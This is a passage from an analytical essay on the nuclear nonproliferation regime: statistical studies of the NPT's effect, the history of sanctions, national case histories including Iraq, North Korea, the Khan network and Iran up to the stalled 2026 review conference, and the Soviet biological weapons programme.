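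Pursuit of the bomb is 5.8 times as common outside the treaty as inside. If the treaty had no effect and the whole difference came from governments that secretly wanted the bomb, those governments would have to be at least 5.8 times as common among non-members as among members, even after matching. The imbalance would have to be greater still if other governments sometimes pursued the bomb too. For the broader measure, the minimum is 10.6 times.

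This is a lot of selection to remain after matching, but it is possible. A secret wish for the bomb would give a government a strong reason to refuse to sign the treaty, and would affect its pursuit of nuclear weapons more directly than almost anything researchers can observe. A state's record on 280 other treaties is better evidence of its general attitude to international commitments than of its nuclear plans.

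Domestic politics may be another omitted influence. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, argue that since the 1970s, decisions to give up nuclear weapons have been closely associated with decisions to embrace the global economy. A ruling coalition that relies on foreign trade and investment has reasons to join the NPT and to avoid the bomb, even if the treaty has no influence on the coalition.

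Statistical studies often use a country's volume of trade to represent its openness, but Solingen and Malnight think this is a poor guide to what the ruling coalition wants. Their example is South Korea's president Park Chung-hee, who adopted an outward-looking economic model in 1964, when the country still traded very little. Park's government nevertheless started a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, so an outward-looking economy does not guarantee restraint.

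Members are also hard to compare with non-members because, by 2000, almost every state except India, Israel, Pakistan and Cuba had joined the treaty. No non-member closely resembled Germany or Japan in the 1990s, so even matching methods have to rely on a few unusual countries and on earlier years, when many more states had yet to join. The data end before North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003.

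### Whether statistics can answer the question

Researchers can't assign NPT membership by lottery, so members and non-members may differ by more than chance. Bressler therefore suggests that the question of the treaty's effect may be one of what the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call "fundamentally unidentified questions". In such questions, a possible cause is so entangled with other influences that the available data can't isolate its effect.

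Even so, Bressler thinks the treaty probably did restrain proliferation. In a companion essay, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Bressler argues that inspections have revealed information that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The essay also suggests that membership may strengthen domestic groups with an interest in compliance, such as nuclear power plant operators, who don't want a breach to disrupt their business.

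The clean record under safeguards is weaker evidence for inspections than it seems, because a state determined to build a bomb can leave the treaty before finishing one, as North Korea did. The case for inspections rests more on deterrence, which is rarely visible in a dataset.

Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, gives a broader reason to distrust the statistics. Bell took 31 variables that earlier studies had treated as significant determinants of proliferation and tested them with three methods:

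- Extreme bounds analysis estimates a relationship again and again with different combinations of other variables, to see whether it survives.
- Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and checks its predictions against the rest.
- Random forests combine many decision trees, which repeatedly split the cases into groups, and can find complicated relationships that an ordinary regression would miss.

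Only a minority of the variables explained the existing pattern well, and even fewer improved predictions. This matters for Fuhrmann and Lupu's result because their method depends on pairing states that are alike in the factors that drive proliferation. If researchers don't know what those factors are, they can't be sure they have matched states on the right ones.

Bell's tests don't show that these variables have no effect. As Solingen and Malnight explain, a real cause can correlate weakly with proliferation because it works through another variable or because researchers measure it badly. Its effect may also depend on other conditions or change over time. Kaplow's *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) examines change over time, which most earlier work had neglected.

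Research on other treaties also suggests caution. In Nautilus' *Do international treaties work*, a researcher describes a review that searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 reported enough detail to combine. The review concluded that treaties had "mostly failed to produce their intended effects". If the NPT cut the odds of a state pursuing nuclear weapons by 85 percent, it would be a remarkable exception. It could be one, since few treaties have both international inspectors and powerful states willing to punish violators.

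### The hidden effect of sanctions

Sanctions have rarely worked against nuclear programmes once governments have imposed them. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Nicholas Miller found that American sanctions succeeded in three of 22 cases in which a programme had already begun. The failures included sanctions on South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

In an earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argued that this record is the product of a selection effect. During the 1970s, the US Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Governments that depended heavily on American trade, aid or protection therefore tended not to start programmes. The governments that did start them were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, and sanctions rarely changed their minds.

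Suppose twenty governments are tempted to build a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters fifteen of them, and actual sanctions stop one of the five that go ahead. Someone who looked only at imposed sanctions would see a 20 percent success rate, even though the policy had stopped sixteen of the twenty governments. Selection makes sanctions look less effective than they are, but has the opposite effect for the NPT.

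Miller tested the argument on countries from 1950 to 2000. If the argument is right, dependence on the United States should have discouraged nuclear programmes mainly after the threat of sanctions became credible. The data fit this pattern even when Miller controlled for NPT membership, which suggests that sanctions had an effect separate from the treaty's.

The few cases where sanctions succeeded also fit this explanation. South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before the American sanctions laws of the 1970s, so they hadn't expected such a penalty. Iraq and, for a time, Iran backed down when sanctions proved harsher than they had expected.

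The effect of American sanctions alone is harder to estimate. In a roundtable on Miller's book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Fuhrmann points out that Miller compares the years before and after 1976, while the NPT took effect in 1970. The treaty may therefore have caused some of the change that Miller attributes to American law. Adding a variable for the years after 1970 wouldn't easily separate the two effects, because the periods overlap so much.

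Fuhrmann also suggests that the treaty may have changed the rules for every state, including those that never joined, and made sanctions easier to justify. If so, his comparison of members with non-members would understate the treaty's effect, because non-members would have been under some restraint too.

Other reviewers in the roundtable add possible causes. Julia Macdonald notes that the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s to restrict what they sold. Andrew Coe argues that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He reasons that if the United States had let its friends acquire nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have let its own friends do the same, and both would have lost influence. Both therefore had good reason to oppose proliferation everywhere.

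The treaty, the American laws and the export controls all appeared within about a decade, so their effects are very difficult to separate. This is a much bigger problem for anyone who hopes to copy one part alone, such as a treaty with no credible penalties behind it, than for the claim that the regime as a whole reduced proliferation, because all three belong to the regime.

### Compliance and the record of other members

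In the *Compliance* chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb*, Kaplow (2022) argues that NPT membership is a bargain in which each state gives up nuclear weapons only as long as others do. Governments are unsure whether others will comply, so they judge by the regime's recent record. Members become more likely to cheat when violations are common, and less likely after years with few. Kaplow supports this argument with statistical tests on weapons programmes in NPT states and with the history of Japan's deliberations about the bomb.

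Looking only at members avoids part of the selection problem, because a state's reasons for joining can't easily explain why its behaviour later changes with what others do. But a common cause, such as a black market in nuclear technology, could tempt several members to cheat at about the same time, which would look as if they were copying one another.

Kaplow describes the regime as "both successful and fragile". If Kaplow is right, compliance and cheating both reinforce themselves, so the treaty lowers the yearly rate of violations without holding it constant. A few violations close together could raise the rate for many states at once. A long record of success would then be a poor guide to how the regime would perform after a serious shock.

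Punishment is also inconsistent. In the chapter *Enforcement*, Kaplow finds that violators are less likely to face costly penalties if they belong to more of the regime's agreements. Other states treat membership as evidence of a violator's true preferences when they decide whether to punish it. This may be sensible on average, but it suggests a government could sign several agreements partly to win more lenient treatment.

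The regime might even increase some states' ability to build a bomb, because the NPT promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, much of which is also useful for weapons. In his review of Kaplow's book, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf credits the treaty with slowing proliferation but also mentions its role in fostering nuclear latency, the capacity to build a bomb without having built one. Brown and Kaplow, whose research Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) discuss, found that technical cooperation through the IAEA raises the risk of proliferation. A state that stays in the treaty may therefore need less time to build a bomb if it later decides to.

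Even a treaty that only screened its members could be useful. Kaplow (2015) argues in a working paper that when several agreements screen for slightly different preferences, governments can better judge one another's intentions by looking at which ones each state joins. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, similarly propose judging the NPT by both how many violations it prevents and how well it exposes them, since other states can punish only the violations they know about.

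Exposing violations may not stop a weapons program without effective punishment, though. In North Korea, the case Peh and Park study, inspectors exposed the violations but the government still built the bomb.

### From pursuit to use

These studies measure whether states seek nuclear weapons. A regression can't estimate the NPT's effect on whether states use them in war, because none has since 1945. The annual chance of nuclear war is also very uncertain, even after eighty years without one. If it had been 3.7 percent every year, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of avoiding nuclear war for all eighty years.

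A large fall in the pursuit of nuclear weapons could produce a much smaller fall in their use, because nine states already have them. Suppose the regime prevented three more states from acquiring them. If all twelve would have been equally likely to use their weapons, keeping out those three lowers the yearly rate of use by a quarter. If the danger came instead from pairs of nuclear states that might fight each other, there would be 36 such pairs instead of 66, or 45 percent fewer.

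Both figures are well below the 85 percent fall in the odds of pursuit. The reduction would be larger if the three newcomers were especially likely to use their weapons or lose control of them, and smaller if having the bomb made them and their rivals more cautious. We can't tell which is true from data on who pursued nuclear weapons between 1970 and 2000.

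## Case histories of nuclear programmes

A regression can show that treaty members pursue nuclear weapons less often, but not why a particular government stopped. The history of a single programme can sometimes explain that decision, using evidence from cabinet papers, defectors and inspectors who eventually gained access. In each case, the nonproliferation regime may have changed what the government wanted, delayed its work, exposed it or made no difference.

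### Sweden and Australia

Sweden and Australia were on McNamara's list of likely nuclear states. Sweden's military research institute began studying atomic weapons in 1945, and in 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for Sweden to have them. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it could, which Carl Robichaud quotes in Asterisk as an example of the pessimism of those years. But Sweden's governing Social Democrats were split over the bomb and kept postponing the decision, while the armed forces lost interest as they realised how much it would take from the budget for aircraft and ships. By the time Sweden signed the NPT in 1968, it had in effect already decided against building the bomb.

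Supply arrangements had more influence than the treaty. From the late 1950s the United States offered Sweden cheap enriched fuel for peaceful use only. Swedish reactors running on local uranium could have produced plutonium free of foreign conditions, but they looked expensive next to the American offer.

Australia's interest lasted longer. Its government tried to obtain British weapons in the late 1950s, and John Gorton, who became prime minister in 1968, openly distrusted the NPT. In 1969 his government planned a power reactor at Jervis Bay, south of Sydney, that could also have produced plutonium for a bomb. Gorton signed the treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it. His successor shelved the reactor in 1971, largely because of its cost, and a new Labor government ratified the treaty in January 1973. The NPT had more effect in Australia than in Sweden, because it forced ministers to decide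 whether to keep the option of building a bomb. The treaty didn't change Gorton's mind, but its ratification meant that no later prime minister could quietly return to his policy.

### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from South Korea. Around the same time, Park Chung-hee's government began to seek its own nuclear weapons. It arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and negotiated for a research reactor from Canada. India had made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a Canadian research reactor, so American officials began to examine such purchases more closely. By the end of 1974, about three years after the programme began, they had concluded that Park wanted nuclear weapons.

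The United States threatened to withhold loans for power reactors and eventually to reconsider its whole security relationship with South Korea. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and gave up the French plant in January 1976. The pressure took away Park's means of building a bomb, but he seems to have wanted one until his death in 1979.

Taiwan began its programme around 1967, after China's first nuclear test, and joined the NPT in 1970. Its scientists had a Canadian-built research reactor from 1973 and worked on separating plutonium. Under American pressure, Taiwan shut down the reprocessing work in 1977, but it later resumed the work in secret. The programme ended only in 1988, when Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist and CIA informant, fled to the United States. American officials then made Taiwan shut the reactor.

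Both governments depended heavily on the United States, and Miller expected the threat of sanctions to work in such cases. The treaty gave the Americans a standard to hold them to, and inspections made it harder to use declared reactors for weapons. But the treaty and inspections probably would not have stopped Park or Taiwan's leaders if the United States had ignored their weapons programmes.

### Five secret programmes

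Bressler's CSIS essay names five treaty members that tried to cheat. The dates of their attempts are approximate because it is often unclear when research became a weapons effort. For North Korea, the table counts from the first plutonium separation that the country concealed, although it had started building its nuclear complex much earlier.

| State | Secret work began | Exposed | Years hidden | What exposed it |
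|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Inspections after the Gulf War |
| Iran | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | An exiled opposition group |
| Libya | Early 1980s | 2003 | About 20 | Western intelligence, then Libya's own admission |
| North Korea | 1989 | 1992 | 3 | IAEA samples |
| Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Foreign intelligence and an Israeli air strike |

That makes five exposures in about 55 years of hidden work, or a chance of roughly 9 percent per year. At that rate, a programme lasting ten years would have about a 61 percent chance of being exposed. The true figure may be lower, since the table can't include programmes that nobody has discovered. But 61 percent is well above the 20 to 25 percent at which a government would break even in the earlier deterrence example, where the penalty was four times the gain.

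However, the IAEA's ordinary inspections were the first to clearly expose the programme in only one of the five cases. Most of the deterrent effect therefore depended on spies, defectors and exiles. Inspectors were often more useful once a programme had been exposed. After an Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, the IAEA established in detail what Iran had built and which materials it had failed to declare.

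### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Israel bombed its Osirak research reactor in 1981, and historians still disagree about whether Iraq had meant to use the reactor for weapons. After the raid, Iraq secretly started a much larger programme. One of its main methods was electromagnetic separation, which American scientists had used in the Second World War and later abandoned as inefficient. Much of the technique had been public for decades, and exporters paid little attention to the equipment.

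IAEA inspectors visited Iraq regularly throughout the 1980s and reported nothing wrong. At Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research centre, they checked the declared reactors and fuel while weapons scientists worked in other buildings on the same site. The safeguards agreement legally covered all of Iraq's nuclear material, but in practice inspectors compared the government's declarations with what they found at declared locations. They could therefore confirm that the declarations were correct but not that they were complete.

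After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. They found a weapon design and, according to CSIS, about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and experts have since concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test. The uranium was research-reactor fuel from France and the Soviet Union that the IAEA had already recorded, not the product of Iraq's secret plants. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to turn this fuel into a bomb before inspectors could react, but the bombing of January 1991 stopped it. The war did more to stop Iraq than the nonproliferation regime, whose safeguards had neither exposed the secret plants nor deterred the government from planning to seize declared material.

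Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's board confirmed that inspectors had a duty to look for undeclared material as well. The Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997, gave them better means to do so:

- Governments must declare more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material.
- They must report exports of specialised nuclear equipment, which inspectors can compare with what other countries say they have received.
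- Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, and certain places elsewhere, usually at 24 hours' notice or as little as two hours when they are already on the site.
- They can take samples from surfaces, soil and water at these places. Particles too small to see can show that someone has enriched uranium nearby.

South Korea's case is some evidence that the Additional Protocol works. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, the government admitted that its scientists had secretly separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. Neither experiment amounted to a bomb programme, but the prospect of inspectors finding traces gave the government a reason to disclose them first.

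According to Asterisk, 140 states have accepted the protocol, but Syria was not one of them. In about 2001 it began building a reactor in the desert near the Euphrates, with North Korean help, and never declared it. Israel destroyed the building in September 2007. The IAEA first visited the site in 2008 and did not conclude until 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. The agency's board then reported Syria to the Security Council, which imposed no penalty. The air strike ended the project, and the nonproliferation regime did almost nothing except document it carefully afterwards.

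### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which firms made the parts. Pakistan's programme then bought from many of those firms.

Export controls then focused on complete nuclear systems and parts made specially for them. Khan's buyers ordered ordinary-looking components separately, such as steel tubes, vacuum pumps and the inverters that control a centrifuge's speed. Each order could pass as equipment for a textile mill or a power station. Governments added items to their lists when they discovered a purchase, and by then Pakistan often had what it needed or had found another seller. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a broad list of dual-use equipment only in 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq.

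From the late 1980s, Khan turned this purchasing network into a business that sold to other countries. Iran bought centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987. North Korea later received centrifuges, and Libya ordered an entire enrichment plant in the 1990s. The network moved goods through front companies in Dubai, where controls were weak, and gave false names for the final customer. It also had parts made in countries that exporters hardly watched. A factory in Malaysia produced thousands of centrifuge components, and workshops in Turkey and South Africa made other equipment for Libya.

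American and British intelligence agencies infiltrated Khan's network and broke it up. They recruited at least one of its suppliers, a Swiss engineer, and watched its shipments for years before acting. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Muammar Gaddafi's government had already begun secret talks with Britain and the United States. It renounced its programme that December and handed over materials that included a bomb design from Khan. In February 2004, Khan confessed on Pakistani television. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, but Khan spent five years under house arrest.

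Export controls failed to stop roughly sixteen years of sales, but they made the goods expensive, slow to arrive and sometimes faulty. This mattered most for Libya, the weakest customer, which paid tens of millions of dollars but assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges. Its engineers lacked the tacit knowledge to make a plant work, and suppliers could not provide that knowledge with the equipment. Iran had more engineers and more patience, and eventually built thousands of centrifuges from the designs it had bought.

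Libya gave up its nuclear programme for several reasons. Sanctions over its support for terrorism had hurt its economy, the United States had just invaded Iraq, and the seizure showed Gaddafi how much the West knew. Nonproliferation controls had delayed the programme, and the threat of penalties probably helped persuade Libya to abandon it, but the IAEA had not known it existed. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports of equipment for making nuclear weapons and to outlaw trafficking by private groups.

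### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, largely because the Soviet Union made this a condition for selling it power reactors. The treaty required it to accept inspections within eighteen months, but North Korea delayed until 1992. Meanwhile, it ran a small reactor at Yongbyon and separated plutonium from some of the fuel.

When inspectors arrived, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples instead indicated separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Chemists can estimate these dates because plutonium decays at a predictable rate. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect.

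In 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor. Under an agreement with the United States that October, it froze the reactor and stored the rods in sealed containers monitored by the IAEA. The reactor can make up to about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, so during the eight-year freeze North Korea gave up as much as 48 kilograms. That is enough for about six bombs, by the IAEA's measure of 8 kilograms per bomb. North Korea also abandoned two larger reactors it had been building.

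The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and separated the plutonium in the stored rods. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

North Korea's history shows how much the claim, published by CSIS, that no country has built nuclear weapons under NPT safeguards depends on its wording. North Korea is not known to have completed a bomb while its safeguards agreement was in force. But it had already separated some plutonium as a treaty member, before that agreement took effect, and American intelligence agencies thought this might be enough for one or two weapons. The 8,000 fuel rods yielded perhaps 25 kilograms more. North Korea had produced all of this plutonium while it was a treaty member, and IAEA inspectors had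 monitored the rods for eight years.

Safeguards therefore did not stop North Korea from obtaining the material for a bomb, but they exposed its false declaration within months and meant that it could not use the rods without openly breaking with the treaty. Other governments then had almost four years between the withdrawal and the test. They spent that time in negotiations that failed, in part because war would have exposed millions of people in Seoul to North Korean artillery fire and because China did not want its neighbour to collapse. The nonproliferation regime delayed North Korea's bomb by about a decade but did not change its intention to build one.

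### South Africa

South Africa built its bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its government approved a weapons programme in 1974 and had six completed weapons by the late 1980s. It used its own enrichment process, so denying it foreign centrifuges would have made little difference. In August 1977, a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and South Africa abandoned the test under Western pressure but continued building weapons.

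F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered the programme closed. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk wanted to bring the country out of its isolation before white rule ended. Some observers suspect that his government also didn't want to leave the weapons to one led by the African National Congress. Asterisk dates the dismantlement to 1989, though the work ran into 1991. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, but de Klerk didn't admit until March 1993 that the weapons had existed.

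The nonproliferation regime did little to stop South Africa from building nuclear weapons and may even have added to the isolation that made its leaders want them. It was more useful once they decided to disarm. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a recognised way back into normal trade and diplomacy, and inspectors could compare old production records with the remaining uranium to check that South Africa had hidden none. Without such a procedure, other governments would have had little reason to believe South Africa's account.

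### Lack of interest, alliances and superpower collusion

These cases all involve governments that at least considered the bomb, and most states never did. Robichaud argues in Asterisk that there are only nine nuclear states because the vast majority of countries weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb. About two dozen of them keep some technical capacity as a hedge. That judgement is surely the main reason a small country with no serious enemies has no bomb, so the regime can't be credited with keeping most of its 191 members from building one.

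Lack of interest explains less where governments had the skill to build nuclear weapons and a reason to do so. Sweden dropped the idea before the NPT existed, which supports Robichaud's view, but South Korea and Taiwan clearly wanted weapons. Robichaud also thinks that a global norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than any guarantee, control or threat. That is hard to test because a norm mostly affects which options a cabinet takes seriously.

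Alliances can remove the need for a bomb. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia, and the Soviet Union kept its Warsaw Pact allies from building nuclear weapons. South Korea's programme began just as American troops were leaving, which fits this explanation. But Britain and France built nuclear weapons inside NATO, and Sweden gave up its programme without a formal ally. Protection seems to reduce the demand for a bomb most when the protector also threatens to withdraw that protection. Security guarantees are separate from the nonproliferation regime, so some of the restraint among American allies would probably have happened without the NPT.

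*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, offers a third explanation, based on Coe's point that both superpowers had reason to oppose proliferation everywhere. Their formal model treats the regime as something like a cartel, in which each superpower is tempted to make an exception for a friend but expects the other to do the same. China's nuclear test in 1964 gave both a reason to begin colluding, because it surprised them and showed that a former client could become a nuclear rival.

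Several of the cases fit this model well. The Soviet Union told the United States, its main enemy, about South Africa's test site and pushed North Korea into joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while the United States restrained South Korea and Taiwan. The model also helps explain the failure to stop Pakistan. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its enrichment programme, but resumed it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Pakistan had the means to build a bomb by the end of the 1980s.

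Bressler objects in CSIS that the regime outlived the Cold War. China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined the treaty in the 1990s, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Coe and Vaynman could answer that Russia and the United States still shared an interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small. Both countries supported sanctions on North Korea and Iran after 2006. If collusion does sustain the regime, the warning sign would be the Security Council no longer punishing violators because its permanent members protect their friends. Syria was an early example, and Iran has since become a bigger one.

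The histories support a narrower claim than the regime's defenders usually make. The regime rarely changed a government's intention by itself. It slowed the Libyan and North Korean programmes, exposed the North Korean one, and helped the United States put pressure on allies that depended on American support. Exposure did not prevent a bomb where no powerful state was willing to act on the information. This fits Fuhrmann and Lupu's finding that members pursue weapons less often, but it suggests that some of the effect they estimate came from American and Soviet power.

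### Iran after the attacks

By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent normally used in weapons. That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms for each possible bomb, so the stockpile would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT had produced uranium enriched to this level, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

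The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because Iran had failed for years to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning. The United States joined on 22 June, and the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July.

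PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium* reported that an agreement in Cairo in September 2025 let inspectors return to some undamaged facilities. Iran cancelled the agreement that November, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then, the agency has reported inspections at only one of Iran's 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, so it is one of the less worrying sites for proliferation.

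Inspectors cannot see much of Iran's nuclear programme. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. The agency has also had no access to the workshops that make centrifuges since February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors are supposed to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen Iran's for seventeen months. They have commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The agency and Western governments believe that most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent survived the attacks, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog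 report says Iran must allow inspections*.

The bombing therefore set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but inspectors lost much of what they knew about it. Iraq's experience after 1981 is one reason to worry about this, since a government that loses a visible plant may build a hidden one. Iran says it can't allow normal inspections while the United States threatens further attacks (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that inspectors are ready to return and that there is no technical obstacle. At the agency's board meeting on 19 November, they accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

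On 9 September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. China, Russia and Niger voted against. When the board last did this, in 2006, the Council responded with a series of sanctions. It suspended them under the 2015 nuclear deal, and they returned in 2025. The Arms Control Association judges new action unlikely this time (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026), because Russia and China can veto it and have already argued that the referral has no legal basis. The major powers no longer agree, as they did in 2006, that Iran should face a penalty, which is what one might fear from the collusion argument.

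Iran remains in the NPT for now. Its parliament has debated leaving, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). In September, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said that Iran had not decided whether to leave and that the decision would depend on American behaviour. He added that Iran still follows the late Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons but that "we do not know what will happen in the future", as Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reported.

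### The 2026 review conference

The same dispute deadlocked the NPT's review conference in New York in May 2026. The final draft said that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused the language and objected that the draft had dropped an earlier condemnation of the attacks on its facilities. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet, announced that there was no consensus and did not submit the document for adoption.

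Russia had blocked agreement at the 2022 review conference over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied, and the United States had done so in 2015 over plans for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time, and concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues. A failed conference doesn't change members' legal duties or stop inspections. It is a sign of how little the members can agree on, but it matters less for the spread of weapons than the missing uranium or the divided Security Council.

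This strain has not yet led to a new nuclear-armed state. As of early December 2026, no country beyond the existing nine has tested or announced a weapon. North Korea was the last to join them, in 2006. IAEA head Rafael Grossi has stressed that the size of Iran's stockpile does not mean Iran has a bomb.

India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea built their first nuclear weapons between 1970 and 2006, a rate of about one new nuclear state every nine years. At that rate, there would have been only about an 11 percent chance of twenty years without another, so the long gap since 2006 is modest evidence that the rate has fallen. The eighteen months since the first attacks on Iran are far too short to be much evidence, because even at the old rate there would have been an 85 percent chance that no new nuclear state appeared in that time. A government that decided in 2025 to build a bomb might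 also need several years to finish it, although Iran would have a considerable head start if it can still reach its 60 percent enriched uranium.

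## Biological and chemical weapons: treaties with and without inspection

Almost every state in the nuclear histories dealt with the same inspectors, so those cases can't show how much difference inspection makes. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons allow a rough comparison. Both ban a whole class of weapon for every member, but only the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate. Syria carried out hundreds of chemical attacks in its civil war, while no state is known to have made a large biological attack since Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War. If inspection were the main thing that keeps states from using these weapons, chemical attacks should be rarer than biological ones.

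### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and was a member from the day it took effect in March 1975, but it was expanding its biological weapons work during those years. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making vaccines and medicines, which came to run dozens of institutes and factories. Military laboratories continued their own older programme, and the agriculture ministry developed diseases to use against crops and livestock. In the early 1980s Biopreparat opened a large plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and kept it ready to mass-produce anthrax if war came. The programme employed 50,000 or more people, many of whom joined after the Soviet Union had promised not to have biological weapons.

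Many Soviet officials assumed that the United States was cheating too. Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but Soviet inspectors had no way to check this. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, later wrote that he had believed in a hidden American programme until December 1991, when he toured former weapons sites in the United States and found nothing.

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city now called Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB removed hospital records. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980 and received the same one. Without a right to visit the city, American officials could not disprove it, and some respected Western scientists found it plausible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson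 reached Sverdlovsk in 1992. The team mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, a pattern that bad meat could not explain.

The decisive evidence about the wider programme came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described its size. The British and American governments raised the programme privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors saw buildings and equipment that made little sense for vaccine work. Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief in 1979, admitted the programme early in 1992 and banned it that April. In May he said publicly that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk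 outbreak. Alibek left for the United States later that year and supplied much more detail.

Nobody outside Russia has been able to confirm that the work ended. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to visit one another's sites, but Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. The US State Department's 2025 report on arms control compliance still raised concerns about research in Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to The Washington Times (2025). Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the same report as saying that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme. These are one government's assessments, and the BWC gives other members no routine way to check them.

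The Soviet case is awkward for defenders of the BWC. The treaty failed to stop the largest biological weapons programme in history and, for fourteen years, failed to expose it. It also probably had little to do with why the Soviet Union never used its stockpile in war.

### Iraq and South Africa

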